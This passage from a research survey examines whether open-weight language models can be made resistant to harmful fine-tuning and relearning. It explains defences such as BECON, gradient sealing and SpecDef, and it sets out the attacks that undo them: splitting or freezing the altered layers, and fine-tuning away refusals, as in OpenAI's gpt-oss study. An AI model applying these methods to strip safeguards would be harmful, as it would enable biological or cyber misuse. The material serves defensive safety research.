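Sharpness-aware training and Vaccine both help a little against weak attacks and fail against longer ones. In tests by Rosati and colleagues (2026), sharpness-aware training added almost nothing to NPO. In the RepNoise experiments, Vaccine lowered harmfulness from 0.47 to 0.28 after the weakest attack, but made no difference once the attacker used 10,000 examples. These similar results are some evidence that relearning and harmful fine-tuning defeat such defences in the same way, by moving the model out of the protected neighbourhood.

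For small $\rho$, the inner maximum in the sharpness-aware objective is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2.$$

So the method adds a penalty on the size of the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues arrived at a similar penalty from the immunization side. Their method, BECON, takes a small step that lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ on harmful data, as an attacker would, and penalizes the improvement:

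$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_H\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert_2}\right)\approx\rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert_2.$$

The released weights should then lie on a plateau, where harmful training makes little progress at first. If the unlearning method is gradient ascent, $\ell_f$ is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, so the two gradients have the same size and the two defences penalize the same quantity to first order.

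With NPO the two penalties differ, because a forget text stops contributing to the NPO gradient once it becomes unlikely. A sharpness penalty on NPO can therefore be small even when the attacker's gradient is large. This may be one reason sharpness-aware training added so little to NPO, but nobody appears to have tested this.

BECON also makes the loss surface much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. It does this by splitting each batch of harmful data into small groups, then raising the largest gradient among the groups and lowering the smallest. In a test where a fifth of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, ordinary safety training left 23.9 per cent of responses harmful. The steepness terms alone reduced this to 20.1 per cent, the plateau term alone to 10.4 per cent, and all the terms together to 3.7 per cent.

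Because these terms only describe how the model should respond to training, Nguyen and colleagues could add them to NPO as easily as to refusal training. They did so with Zephyr-7B and WMDP biology, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on samples from the forget set. They report unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus accuracy, and the figures here are converted to accuracy. Three passes through the attack data raised accuracy from 26 to 51 per cent for plain NPO but left it at 26 per cent with BECON. With 60 relearning samples, accuracy was 63 per cent for plain NPO, about the same as for the original Zephyr in other studies, and 36 per cent with BECON.

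This is the clearest case of a defence that works on both problems. However, the attacker used the same forget set as the defender, so the attack did not test generalization as the immunization conditions define it. Nguyen and colleagues kept the attacker's and defender's data separate in their experiments on harmful fine-tuning.

Those experiments also ran for much longer. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data and measured the percentage of harmful responses. (Booster, in the fifth column, also penalizes the improvement from a simulated harmful step.)

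| Passes through the attack data | TAR | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 55.1% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 59.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |

BECON almost completely prevented harm for five passes of harmful fine-tuning and had largely failed by fifty. Nguyen and colleagues say that it slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. The relearning figures above cover at most three passes, within the range where BECON also worked against harmful fine-tuning, so they do not show that unlearned knowledge would stay hidden longer than refusals lasted. The harmful fine-tuning results come from a single random seed, so differences of a point or two between BECON and Booster mean little.

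They tested trainability by fine-tuning the immunized and original models on three harmless tasks. The immunized model scored 93.5 per cent on judging the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 93.9 for the original, 88.5 on sorting news articles, compared with 84.1, and 16.0 on school mathematics, compared with 18.2. It also scored several points lower on two of four tests of general ability. The main relearning experiment measured only unlearning effectiveness, so it does not show whether combining NPO with BECON meets the trainability or stability conditions.

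Vaccine also preserved most of the model's trainability, but this is less useful because it gave so little protection. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with harmful data, the Vaccine model learned the task nearly as well as the ordinary safety-trained model, but it gave harmful responses to 44.2 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 36.3 per cent for the ordinary model.

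### Unlearning in advance

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats immunization as a kind of unlearning done before the model has learned anything. Under the paper's definition, an attack succeeds only if it raises the forbidden ability above one threshold and leaves ordinary abilities above another. A model is preemptively unlearned if no attack in a stated class succeeds and the defence has not lowered the model's ordinary abilities too much at release.

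This closely matches the resistance and stability conditions but omits trainability. A model that broke down whenever anyone fine-tuned it would qualify. So would a TAR model that loses its general abilities under attack, as long as it was useful enough at release.

Li and colleagues tested whether existing unlearning methods already meet this definition. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on most of TOFU's invented authors but left out 20. For each of these 20, they gave the defender four facts and the attacker eight different ones. They applied NPO, RMU and two other unlearning methods to the defender's facts, which the model did not know, and then fine-tuned on the attacker's. Fine-tuning raised extraction strength, the measure that Chen and colleagues used, on the attacker's facts from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU.

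These models had nothing to relearn, so the experiment isolates the speed of learning. Relearning attacks usually measure this together with the recovery of old knowledge. The unlearned models finished with lower scores than the untreated one, so the methods offered some protection even with no knowledge to remove, but they did not prevent the models from learning the new facts.

Li and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much the forbidden ability $S$ can increase in one small step of training:

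$$\Delta S\le\eta\,L\,\lVert\Pi g\rVert_2+O(\eta^2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ limits how sharply $S$ can change, and $\Pi g$ is the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden ability. An unlearning method can make $S$ low at release without making $\Pi g$ small. The bound covers a single step, and gradients that start small can grow during training.

Their defence makes these gradients small by using a flat region of the model's activation functions. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. Many language models use functions whose output is nearly flat when the sum is strongly negative. The derivative there is close to zero, so almost no gradient passes through the unit.

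The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on the defender's sample of forbidden material and records which sums rise. It then trains the original weights to keep those sums strongly negative on forbidden text. Two more loss terms suppress forbidden answers at release and preserve performance on ordinary text. Li and colleagues call this gradient sealing.

The researchers checked that the defender can predict which units matter. The ranking of units by how much they changed on the defender's facts had a correlation of 0.617 with the ranking on the attacker's. When the researchers blocked updates through the top tenth of units during an attack, the model's gain on the attacker's facts fell by 24 per cent, more than when they blocked the same number of random units. These units contribute to learning, but the model made about three quarters of the gain without them. The researchers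 also controlled the attacker's training in this test, whereas a released defence has to keep the units closed without that control. An attack can change earlier layers, which may push the units' sums back into the range where gradients flow.

Li and colleagues report that the full method resists fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods on both TOFU and WMDP. They also suggest that sealing could strengthen ordinary unlearning against relearning. If it does, the transfer will resemble BECON's in adding a term that obstructs training to a separate term that removes or suppresses knowledge.

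### Copying behaviour into a damaged network

Distillation after unlearning protects a model without making it harder to train. In an idealized first test, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*) took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate the outputs of a reference model that had never learned it. The imitator behaved like the reference model, but a short fine-tune brought the knowledge back. So even a perfect match in outputs gave little protection when the imitator started from the original weights.

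They then trained a randomly initialized network on an unlearned model's outputs. The new network picked up the behaviour in those outputs but not the hidden knowledge, which the outputs did not contain. Training a network from scratch takes a great deal of compute, so their practical method instead mixes the unlearned model's weights with random ones and trains the result to match the original unlearned model's outputs. Adding more randomness destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires longer training to restore the model's other abilities. The method resembles the weight distortion that Siddiqui and colleagues applied to image classifiers.

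At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as robust to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining used. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, which matters because the need for accurate labels is a main obstacle to filtering. These results come from small models trained on artificial language and arithmetic tasks. Lee and colleagues also found that the method improved robustness on WMDP.

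Distillation comes closest to meeting the definition of unlearning, which is to match the retrained reference model, because the distilled model was as robust as the reference model in the artificial tasks. Nothing in the procedure deliberately slows later training, so the distilled model should be about as easy to train as any other, including on harmful data.

The method is also unlikely to help much with refusals. A refusal-trained model gives few harmful answers, but its ordinary answers contain most of the general knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on. The new network would learn that knowledge along with the refusals, so an attacker would only have to remove the refusals.

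## Mathematical results on what can be guaranteed

An experiment can show that a defence withstood certain attacks, but someone else may try a different learning rate, optimizer or dataset. A proof could cover attacks that nobody has run. The most useful proof would give a lower bound on recovery time, meaning the minimum number of updates that any attacker of a stated kind must make. Researchers have tried to derive such a bound from the shape of the loss around the released weights and from the information the model still contains.

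### How curvature limits the learning rate

Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and its loss is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, which is lowest at zero. The second derivative, $h$, is the curvature. The gradient is $h\theta$, so an update with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta h\theta_t=(1-\eta h)\,\theta_t.$$

Each update moves the weight closer to zero if $\eta$ is below $2/h$, but if $\eta$ is above $2/h$, each update overshoots zero and lands further away, so training diverges. A more sharply curved loss therefore needs a smaller learning rate.

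The delay comes from having to use the same small learning rate everywhere. Take two weights with different curvatures:

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v)=\tfrac12\left(\sigma_{\max}u^2+\sigma_{\min}v^2\right).$$

Gradient descent uses one learning rate for both $u$ and $v$, and that rate must be below $2/\sigma_{\max}$ for $u$ to converge. At a rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$, $u$ reaches zero in one update, but each update multiplies $v$ by only $1-\sigma_{\min}/\sigma_{\max}$. The ratio $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is the condition number. If $\kappa$ is 100, $v$ shrinks by one per cent per update and needs 459 updates to fall to a hundredth of its initial value. If $\kappa$ is 10,000, $v$ needs about 46,000 updates.

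For a model with many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Near a minimum, its singular values are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest one limits the learning rate.

A defender has to make the harmful loss either much steeper in some directions than in others, or so steep that the permitted updates are too small to register in the computer's limited precision. Multiplying every curvature by the same number would not by itself slow an attacker, who could divide the learning rate by that number and follow the same path.

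### Immunization by condition number

Zheng and Yeh introduced a method called IMMA in 2024 to immunize image generators, but it left open what exactly an immunized model is and when one can exist. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, answer both questions for a very simple kind of model. The developer releases a linear feature extractor, a square matrix $\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into features $x^\top\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and trains a linear classifier on the features by gradient descent with a squared loss. If $X$ is the table of the attacker's inputs, the Hessian is, up to a constant,

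$$H(\theta)=\theta^\top K\theta,\qquad K=X^\top X.$$

Let $H_H$ be the Hessian for the harmful data and $H_P$ the one for the data the model was meant to handle, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which stands for using the raw inputs. The model is immunized if

$$\kappa(H_H(\theta))\gg\kappa(H_H(I)),\qquad \kappa(H_P(\theta))\le\kappa(H_P(I)),$$

and if it still performs well on the intended task. These three requirements correspond to resistance, trainability and stability in the immunization conditions. However, "much greater" sets no particular number of updates that an attacker must exceed.

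An example with two input features shows how such a $\theta$ can exist. Suppose the first feature is large and the second small in the harmful data, so that $K$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the sizes are reversed in the harmless data. Both tasks then start with a condition number of 100. If the extractor multiplies the second feature by 0.1, the harmless Hessian becomes the identity, with a condition number of 1. The harmful Hessian becomes diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, with a condition number of 10,000. By the figures above, the harmful task now takes tens of thousands of updates instead of hundreds, while the harmless task has become easier.

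If the same feature had been large in both datasets, any rescaling would have affected both tasks alike. Zheng and colleagues show that, in general, immunization depends on the angles between the main directions of variation in the two datasets. When those directions line up perfectly, no extractor can slow one task and speed up the other. This could be a serious problem for hazardous biology, whose texts presumably look much like those of ordinary biology.

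Their training method adds one term that raises the harmful condition number and another that lowers the harmless one. They prove that a small enough step on either term moves its condition number in the intended direction if the relevant extreme singular value is unique. The proof treats each term separately, but in practice they train on both terms and the ordinary loss together, and they acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold in that case.

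On a house-price regression, the method multiplied the condition number for the harmful task by about 19 and cut the one for the harmless task to about a twentieth. The effect was smaller in deep networks, which the theory does not cover. In ResNet-18, with photographs of cars as the harmful task, the harmful condition number rose only 2.4-fold, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell from 68.2 to 62.4 per cent. In a vision transformer, the harmful condition number rose 7.9-fold and accuracy rose by one point. In the simple case, the number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, so even a 7.9-fold rise would mean only about eight times as many updates.

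The guarantee also has a gap, which Nguyen and colleagues point out. The condition number appears in an upper bound on the remaining error, and the error itself can fall quickly even when that bound falls slowly.

An attacker could avoid the delay by rescaling the features or by not using gradient descent. In the two-feature example, multiplying the second feature by 100 lowers the harmful task's condition number from 10,000 to 1. A linear classifier with a squared loss also has an exact solution that can be computed directly. Neither attack needs to recover missing knowledge, because an invertible $\theta$ preserves all the information in the input. Condition-number immunization in this setting therefore affects only how fast gradient descent learns the harmful task.

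### Raising curvature without changing the function

SpecDef uses the same principle in large language models. In the simplest version, a model multiplies its input $x$ by one weight $w$. The defender replaces that weight with two, $w'=\alpha w$ and $c=1/\alpha$, whose product is still $w$. For a squared loss, the curvature with respect to $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial c^2}\,\tfrac12(cw'x-y)^2=(w'x)^2=\alpha^2w^2x^2.$$

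With $\alpha=1{,}000$, the output is unchanged but the curvature in this direction is a million times $w^2x^2$. An attacker who trains all the weights at one learning rate must use a tiny rate to keep $c$ stable, and at that rate the other weights barely move.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues prove a related result for real networks. Parts of the Hessian have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is one of the model's weight matrices and $A$ and $C$ depend on the layers around it. With $\sigma_r$ for the $r$-th largest singular value, they show that

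$$\sigma_1(\nabla^2\mathcal{L})\ \ge\ \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2$$

for any choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The angles $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. Unless a cosine is zero, the defender can push the curvature as high as desired by raising $\sigma_1(B)$. To reduce the risk of poor alignment, SpecDef raises several singular values in several layers.

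The size of the increase depends on the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns. Many language models stop learning at rates below about $10^{-6}$, so Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with a factor of about one million and adjusting it by experiment. The attacker's training then either diverges or uses a learning rate too low to have any effect.

They tested both relearning and harmful fine-tuning, which makes SpecDef one of the few defences with evidence on both. For relearning, they attacked a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with ELM, using WMDP biology questions. For harmful fine-tuning, they attacked Llama-3.1-8B with BeaverTails. They altered 25 singular values in each of five random layers and tried five learning rates with three seeds each. A run counted as diverged if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubled. The table gives the number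 of learning rates, out of five, at which all three runs diverged.

| Factor | Relearning | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 5 |

SpecDef stopped both attacks, but it needed a much larger factor to stop harmful fine-tuning. At intermediate factors, it could help the attacker. Without the defence, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took about 293 updates to reach the target. With a factor of 10,000, at least one run reached it within about 20. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger singular values also produce larger gradients, so a run that does not diverge needs fewer updates. They intend SpecDef to be used only with factors high enough to make every run diverge. A developer who tested it on relearning alone might choose a factor of 2,500 and leave the refusals easier to remove than before.

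Switching to Muon, the most effective of three optimizers that take some account of curvature, did not prevent training from diverging at factors of 100,000 and above. Scores on general tests changed by about one point at most, even with a factor of one billion.

The mathematics behind these results is weaker than a minimum recovery time. For the fastest standard form of gradient descent on a convex loss, the relevant formula gives

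$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

updates to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss, where $L$ is the largest curvature and $\theta_*$ the target weights. This many updates is enough, but a particular attack may need fewer. The objection to condition-number immunization applies here too. What the experiments demonstrate most clearly is divergence at every learning rate tried.

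SpecDef also fails the trainability condition, because it obstructs training on harmless data as much as on harmful data. A defence aimed at particular data would be more useful, and Rosati and colleagues suggest tying individual singular values to particular kinds of text. Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues pursue this in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (July 2026). A later paper by the same group describes both this work and SpecDef as changing curvature while preserving the model's function, with convergence guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack. If the distribution-specific method relies on large singular values, an attacker outside those assumptions could presumably undo it in the same way as SpecDef.

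### Undoing the defence by adding layers

An attacker can undo SpecDef by spreading a large singular value over several matrices. Take a weight matrix $W$ whose largest singular value is one million. Its singular value decomposition is

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top=\left(U\Sigma^{1/2}\right)\left(\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top\right),$$

where $U$ and $V$ preserve lengths and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values. The attacker replaces the one layer with the two on the right. Their product is still $W$, so the model computes the same function, but the largest singular value of each is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1{,}000$. With three layers in place of one, it would be 100.

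Suppose a network has $n$ layers and $M$ is the largest singular value in any of them. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce this value to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. This puts the defender at a great disadvantage. If the attacker wants to reduce the largest singular value to 1,000, the defender has to raise $M$ from a million to a trillion to make the attacker use four layers in place of each original one instead of two.

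A second theorem shows that only the weight matrices can make the curvature arbitrarily large, provided the data is bounded and the network's other components cannot amplify signals or their derivatives much. A defender who wants unlimited curvature therefore has to put it in those matrices, where the attacker can find and divide it.

The theorem about added layers concerns the largest singular value in any one matrix. Curvature depends on products of several matrices, so the theorem does not on its own give the number of updates the attack will need. For that, Rosati and colleagues ran the attack on the unlearned Llama model with a single altered layer. These are the updates it took to pass 60 per cent on WMDP biology:

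| Layers added | Factor $10^5$ | Factor $10^6$ | Factor $10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 130 | Diverged | Diverged |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | Diverged |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An unaltered model took between 30 and 80 updates in the same experiment. Training failed whenever each piece carried a factor of 1,000 or more, and worked whenever each carried about 316 or less. So for a factor of one million, training failed with the layer split in two but worked with it split in three.

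The attack takes more memory and compute when the defender has altered every layer, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together. In a model with 360 million weights, undoing a factor of 100,000 made the defended model about four times larger, and undoing a factor of ten million made it about ten times larger. For one of these attacks, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The undefended model had lost its refusals within ten updates. If the attack made the defended model lose its refusals in roughly as few updates, the added delay would be a minute or two.

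The published version of SpecDef is easier to undo than this. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can multiply each altered matrix by its compensating matrix to recover the original. The more elaborate attack matters because it should also work on a disguised version of the defence.

Freezing the altered layers would be another easy attack. Since the model computes the same function as before, the gradients for all the other layers are unchanged, apart from rounding. If the defender has changed only five layers, an attacker can freeze those and train the rest at the ordinary speed.

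Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot provide security against motivated attackers. They still think it could help prevent accidents, such as a customer's harmless fine-tune weakening a model's refusals. They also extend the conclusion to any method that tries to maximize training time, which goes further than the two theorems. For example, BECON's plateau term and gradient sealing try to make harmful gradients small instead of making curvature large. The SpecDef paper argues that flat regions should be easy to escape because they permit larger learning rates. This is plausible, but it is not a proof that covers every such method.

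### Why missing information does not guarantee a delay

If obstructing training cannot provide a guarantee, removing knowledge might. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues ask whether the amount of information in a released model can provide a lower bound on recovery time. They measure it by mutual information, which for two quantities $Y$ and $Z$ with finitely many values is

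$$I(Y;Z)=\sum_{y,z}p(y,z)\log_2\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}.$$

The mutual information between $Y$ and $Z$ is zero exactly when they are independent. For example, if $Y$ is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is one bit when $Z$ always reveals the result and zero when $Z$ is the same whatever the result.

Mutual information can describe removal in two ways. The first measures it between the weights and the harmful dataset that a developer might have trained on. Complete filtering makes this zero, because the weights do not depend on data that never entered training. The second measures it between the correct answer and the model's internal representation of a question. When this is zero, no method can read the answer from that representation.

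A certificate would be a function $B$ that turns the information $\gamma(\theta)$ in a released model into a minimum recovery time:

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\le\inf_{A}\tau_A(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the shortest recovery time among the attacks considered, and the inequality must hold for every model in a stated class. If $B(0)$ were 10,000, every model in the class that had no information would withstand at least 10,000 updates.

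The first difficulty is that rescaling the weights, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, can change recovery time while leaving the outputs, and so the information in them, unchanged. If $A$ is the matrix that rescales the weights, plain gradient descent on the rescaled model follows the same path as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

on the original. So weights multiplied by $\alpha$ train as if their learning rate were $\eta/\alpha^2$, and weights divided by $\alpha$ as if it were $\eta\alpha^2$. A certificate that depends only on information has to give all these versions the same minimum, which cannot be longer than the recovery time of the fastest.

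This still leaves open the possibility that every version of a model without the information is slow. A very small example rules that out. Let the input $X$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the correct answer be $Y=X$. The model's output is $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a=0$. The output is then always zero, so it reveals nothing about $Y$, and $I(Y;aX)=0$. Because $X^2=1$, the attacker's loss is

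$$\tfrac12(aX-Y)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

with derivative $a-1$. At $a=0$ the derivative is $-1$, so one update with learning rate 1 gives

$$a=0-1\times(-1)=1$$

and the loss is zero. The model goes from no information to perfect performance in one update.

Perfect filtering can produce the same model. Suppose the model has a second weight $v$ for some useful task, and the developer trains only $v$, on safe data. Then $a$ stays at zero, the released weights are independent of the harmful data, and both kinds of mutual information are zero. No certificate that applies to a class containing this model can guarantee that an attack needs more than one update.

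The example works because the input contains the answer, so the model only has to learn to output it. Henderson and colleagues' first biography task was similar, since the pronouns in the text revealed the answer. A certificate restricted to facts that nobody can infer from the input might avoid the counterexample, but it would then depend on that restriction as well as on the information measure.

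Zero information can also go with no recovery at all. If the output is $abX$, the weights $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ both produce an output of zero and both achieve the lowest possible loss on an objective that rewards such an output. From the first, one update with learning rate 1 reaches $(1,1)$ and solves the task. From the second, both gradients are zero and gradient descent never moves. An unlearning method that checks only its own loss could end at either. (An attacker stuck at the second could escape with almost any small change to the weights.)

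Rosati and colleagues built a larger version by adding two matrices on top of a frozen small language model, Pythia-160M. The first matrix was scaled by a number $s$, and the second was trainable and started at zero. All the released models therefore had identical outputs and no information about the answers at that point in the network. The researchers trained them to sort news articles, always with a learning rate of 0.1, and counted the updates needed to reach 70 per cent accuracy.

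| Scale $s$ | Median updates to 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | Not reached after 500 |

The scale $s$ affects training only by changing the effective learning rate to $0.1s^2$. An attacker who divides the learning rate by $s^2$ gets exactly the same run as at full scale, which took one update. A study that tested only the smallest of these scales, at a learning rate of 0.1, might have reported a strong defence.

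### Training order

The order of the training data can also change recovery time without changing the information. Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, which is also its output, and its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ when the correct answer is $y$. The weight starts at zero, and training lasts five steps with a step size of 0.5. One of the five examples is harmful, and its answer $Y$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. The other four are safe, and their answer is zero.

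The harmful example moves the weight from zero to $0.5Y$, and every safe example after it halves the weight. If the harmful example comes first, four halvings follow and the released weight is $0.03125Y$. If it comes last, the released weight is $0.5Y$. In both cases the sign of the weight reveals $Y$ exactly, so the weight contains one bit of information about it. But the harmful losses at release are

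$$\tfrac12(1-0.03125)^2\approx0.469\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12(1-0.5)^2=0.125.$$

Now an attacker fine-tunes on the harmful example, also with a step size of 0.5. Each step halves the distance to $Y$, which divides the loss by four. The last row is for a model trained without the harmful example.

| Position of the harmful example | Information | Loss at release | Loss after each step | Steps to reach 0.01 |
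|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.469 | 0.117, 0.029, 0.007 | 3 |
| Last | 1 bit | 0.125 | 0.031, 0.008 | 2 |
| Left out | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.125, 0.031, 0.008 | 3 |

Training on the harmful example first gives the same recovery time as leaving it out, even though only the model trained on it contains the answer. The one-step difference grows when the attacker uses a smaller step size. With a fine-tuning step size of 0.01, recovery takes 192 steps if the harmful example came first, 126 if it came last and 195 if the developer left it out.

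The curvature is the same in all these cases, and the recovery times differ only because the starting losses differ. Differences in starting score also made it hard to compare unlearned models with unprotected Llama.

Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia-160M by moving a fixed block of target data to different places in a stream of ordinary text. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. The effect was fairly large for sorting news articles and small for a text-generation task. They did not measure mutual information in these models, so only the one-weight example supports the claim that it stays equal.

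### What the attacker can and cannot do

The results separate information from speed in both directions, but they rest on quite different assumptions about the attacker.

| Result | Attacker it assumes |
|---|---|
| Condition-number immunization slows harmful training | Trains a linear classifier on fixed linear features by gradient descent, with a squared loss and no rescaling |
| SpecDef makes ordinary fine-tuning diverge | Trains the altered layers as released, at a learning rate large enough to have an effect |
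| Added layers restore fast training | Knows about this type of defence and can afford a larger model |
| Zero information allows recovery in one update | Has examples with correct answers and uses plain gradient descent with a suitable learning rate |

Removing information does not guarantee slow recovery, even against a weak attacker. Plain gradient descent is enough in the one-step example, and giving the attacker more knowledge or computing power can only make recovery easier. This result rules out only a guarantee based on information alone, so filtering and unlearning may still slow real attacks.

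Conversely, a developer can slow recovery without removing any information, but only while the attacker does not adapt. SpecDef demonstrates this against ordinary fine-tuning, but an attacker can remove the protection by merging two matrices. A stronger guarantee would need to limit the attacker's progress at every point along every permitted training run. Li and colleagues' bound for gradient sealing limits it for only one small step.

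Removing information provides one strong guarantee, against an attacker who does not have the answers. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning succeeds when the weights contain no information about the answer $Y$. If the attacker's data and the weights together also contain no information about $Y$, then no computation on them can produce any, by the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The attacker will do no better than guessing, even after rescaling the weights, adding layers or training for a million updates.

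This is the setting of benign relearning, and the guarantee is stronger than anything proved for immunization because it holds however much computing power the attacker has. But it covers only facts that the attacker cannot infer from other knowledge, and nobody can yet measure the mutual information in a large model to check that it is zero. It also does not cover an attacker who has the answers, as in most harmful fine-tuning.

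## Evidence from released open-weight models

Most of the models in the experiments described so far existed only for research. A developer releasing a model for download has the more practical problem of estimating beforehand what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI published an unusually detailed attempt at this in August 2025, when it released two open-weight reasoning models called gpt-oss.

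### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, as capable as possible of helping with biological and cyber attacks. They call this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had already trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It had also filtered hazardous text, especially on biology, out of the pretraining data and used only about half of several general biology datasets.

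The imagined attacker has machine-learning expertise, data on the harmful subject and at least $1 million of computing time, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues set that same upper limit on the attacker in their immunization conditions, though attacks in laboratory studies of defences have cost far less.

Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, which cut the refusal rate to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they added question sets, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and training in using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

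They compared the resulting models with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse and also compared gpt-oss with human experts and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about biological threats | Below o3 | No clear difference from any of the three |
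| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | One point above o3 | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Below o3 | Significantly above the others |

The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the rough expert baseline of 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at debugging protocols, even though some of the training data targeted that weakness. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

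Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity helped very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version did better than o3. Without hints, none of the models completed an attack on a simulated network. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up on a promising approach too soon.

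Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" acknowledges that a stronger attack might have used more data, better tools or further pretraining. The study also did no malicious fine-tuning on the three rival open-weight models, so its comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. The paper also warns that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one adds little to the last.

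METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI reported adopting. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent, including a request to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how close either model came to the threshold.

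### Hidden knowledge and new knowledge

For a release decision, it matters little whether an attacker uncovers old knowledge or teaches the model something new. Wallace and colleagues measured the model's capabilities after fine-tuning and did not try to separate the two. They trained the model to answer biology questions from WMDP and other tests, so its correct answers afterwards are weak evidence of what it knew before.

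Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. Removing refusals gave access to knowledge the model already had. The browser let it look up what it did not know, much as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Unlearning might have reduced what the model could say from memory, but it would not have stopped the model from looking things up.

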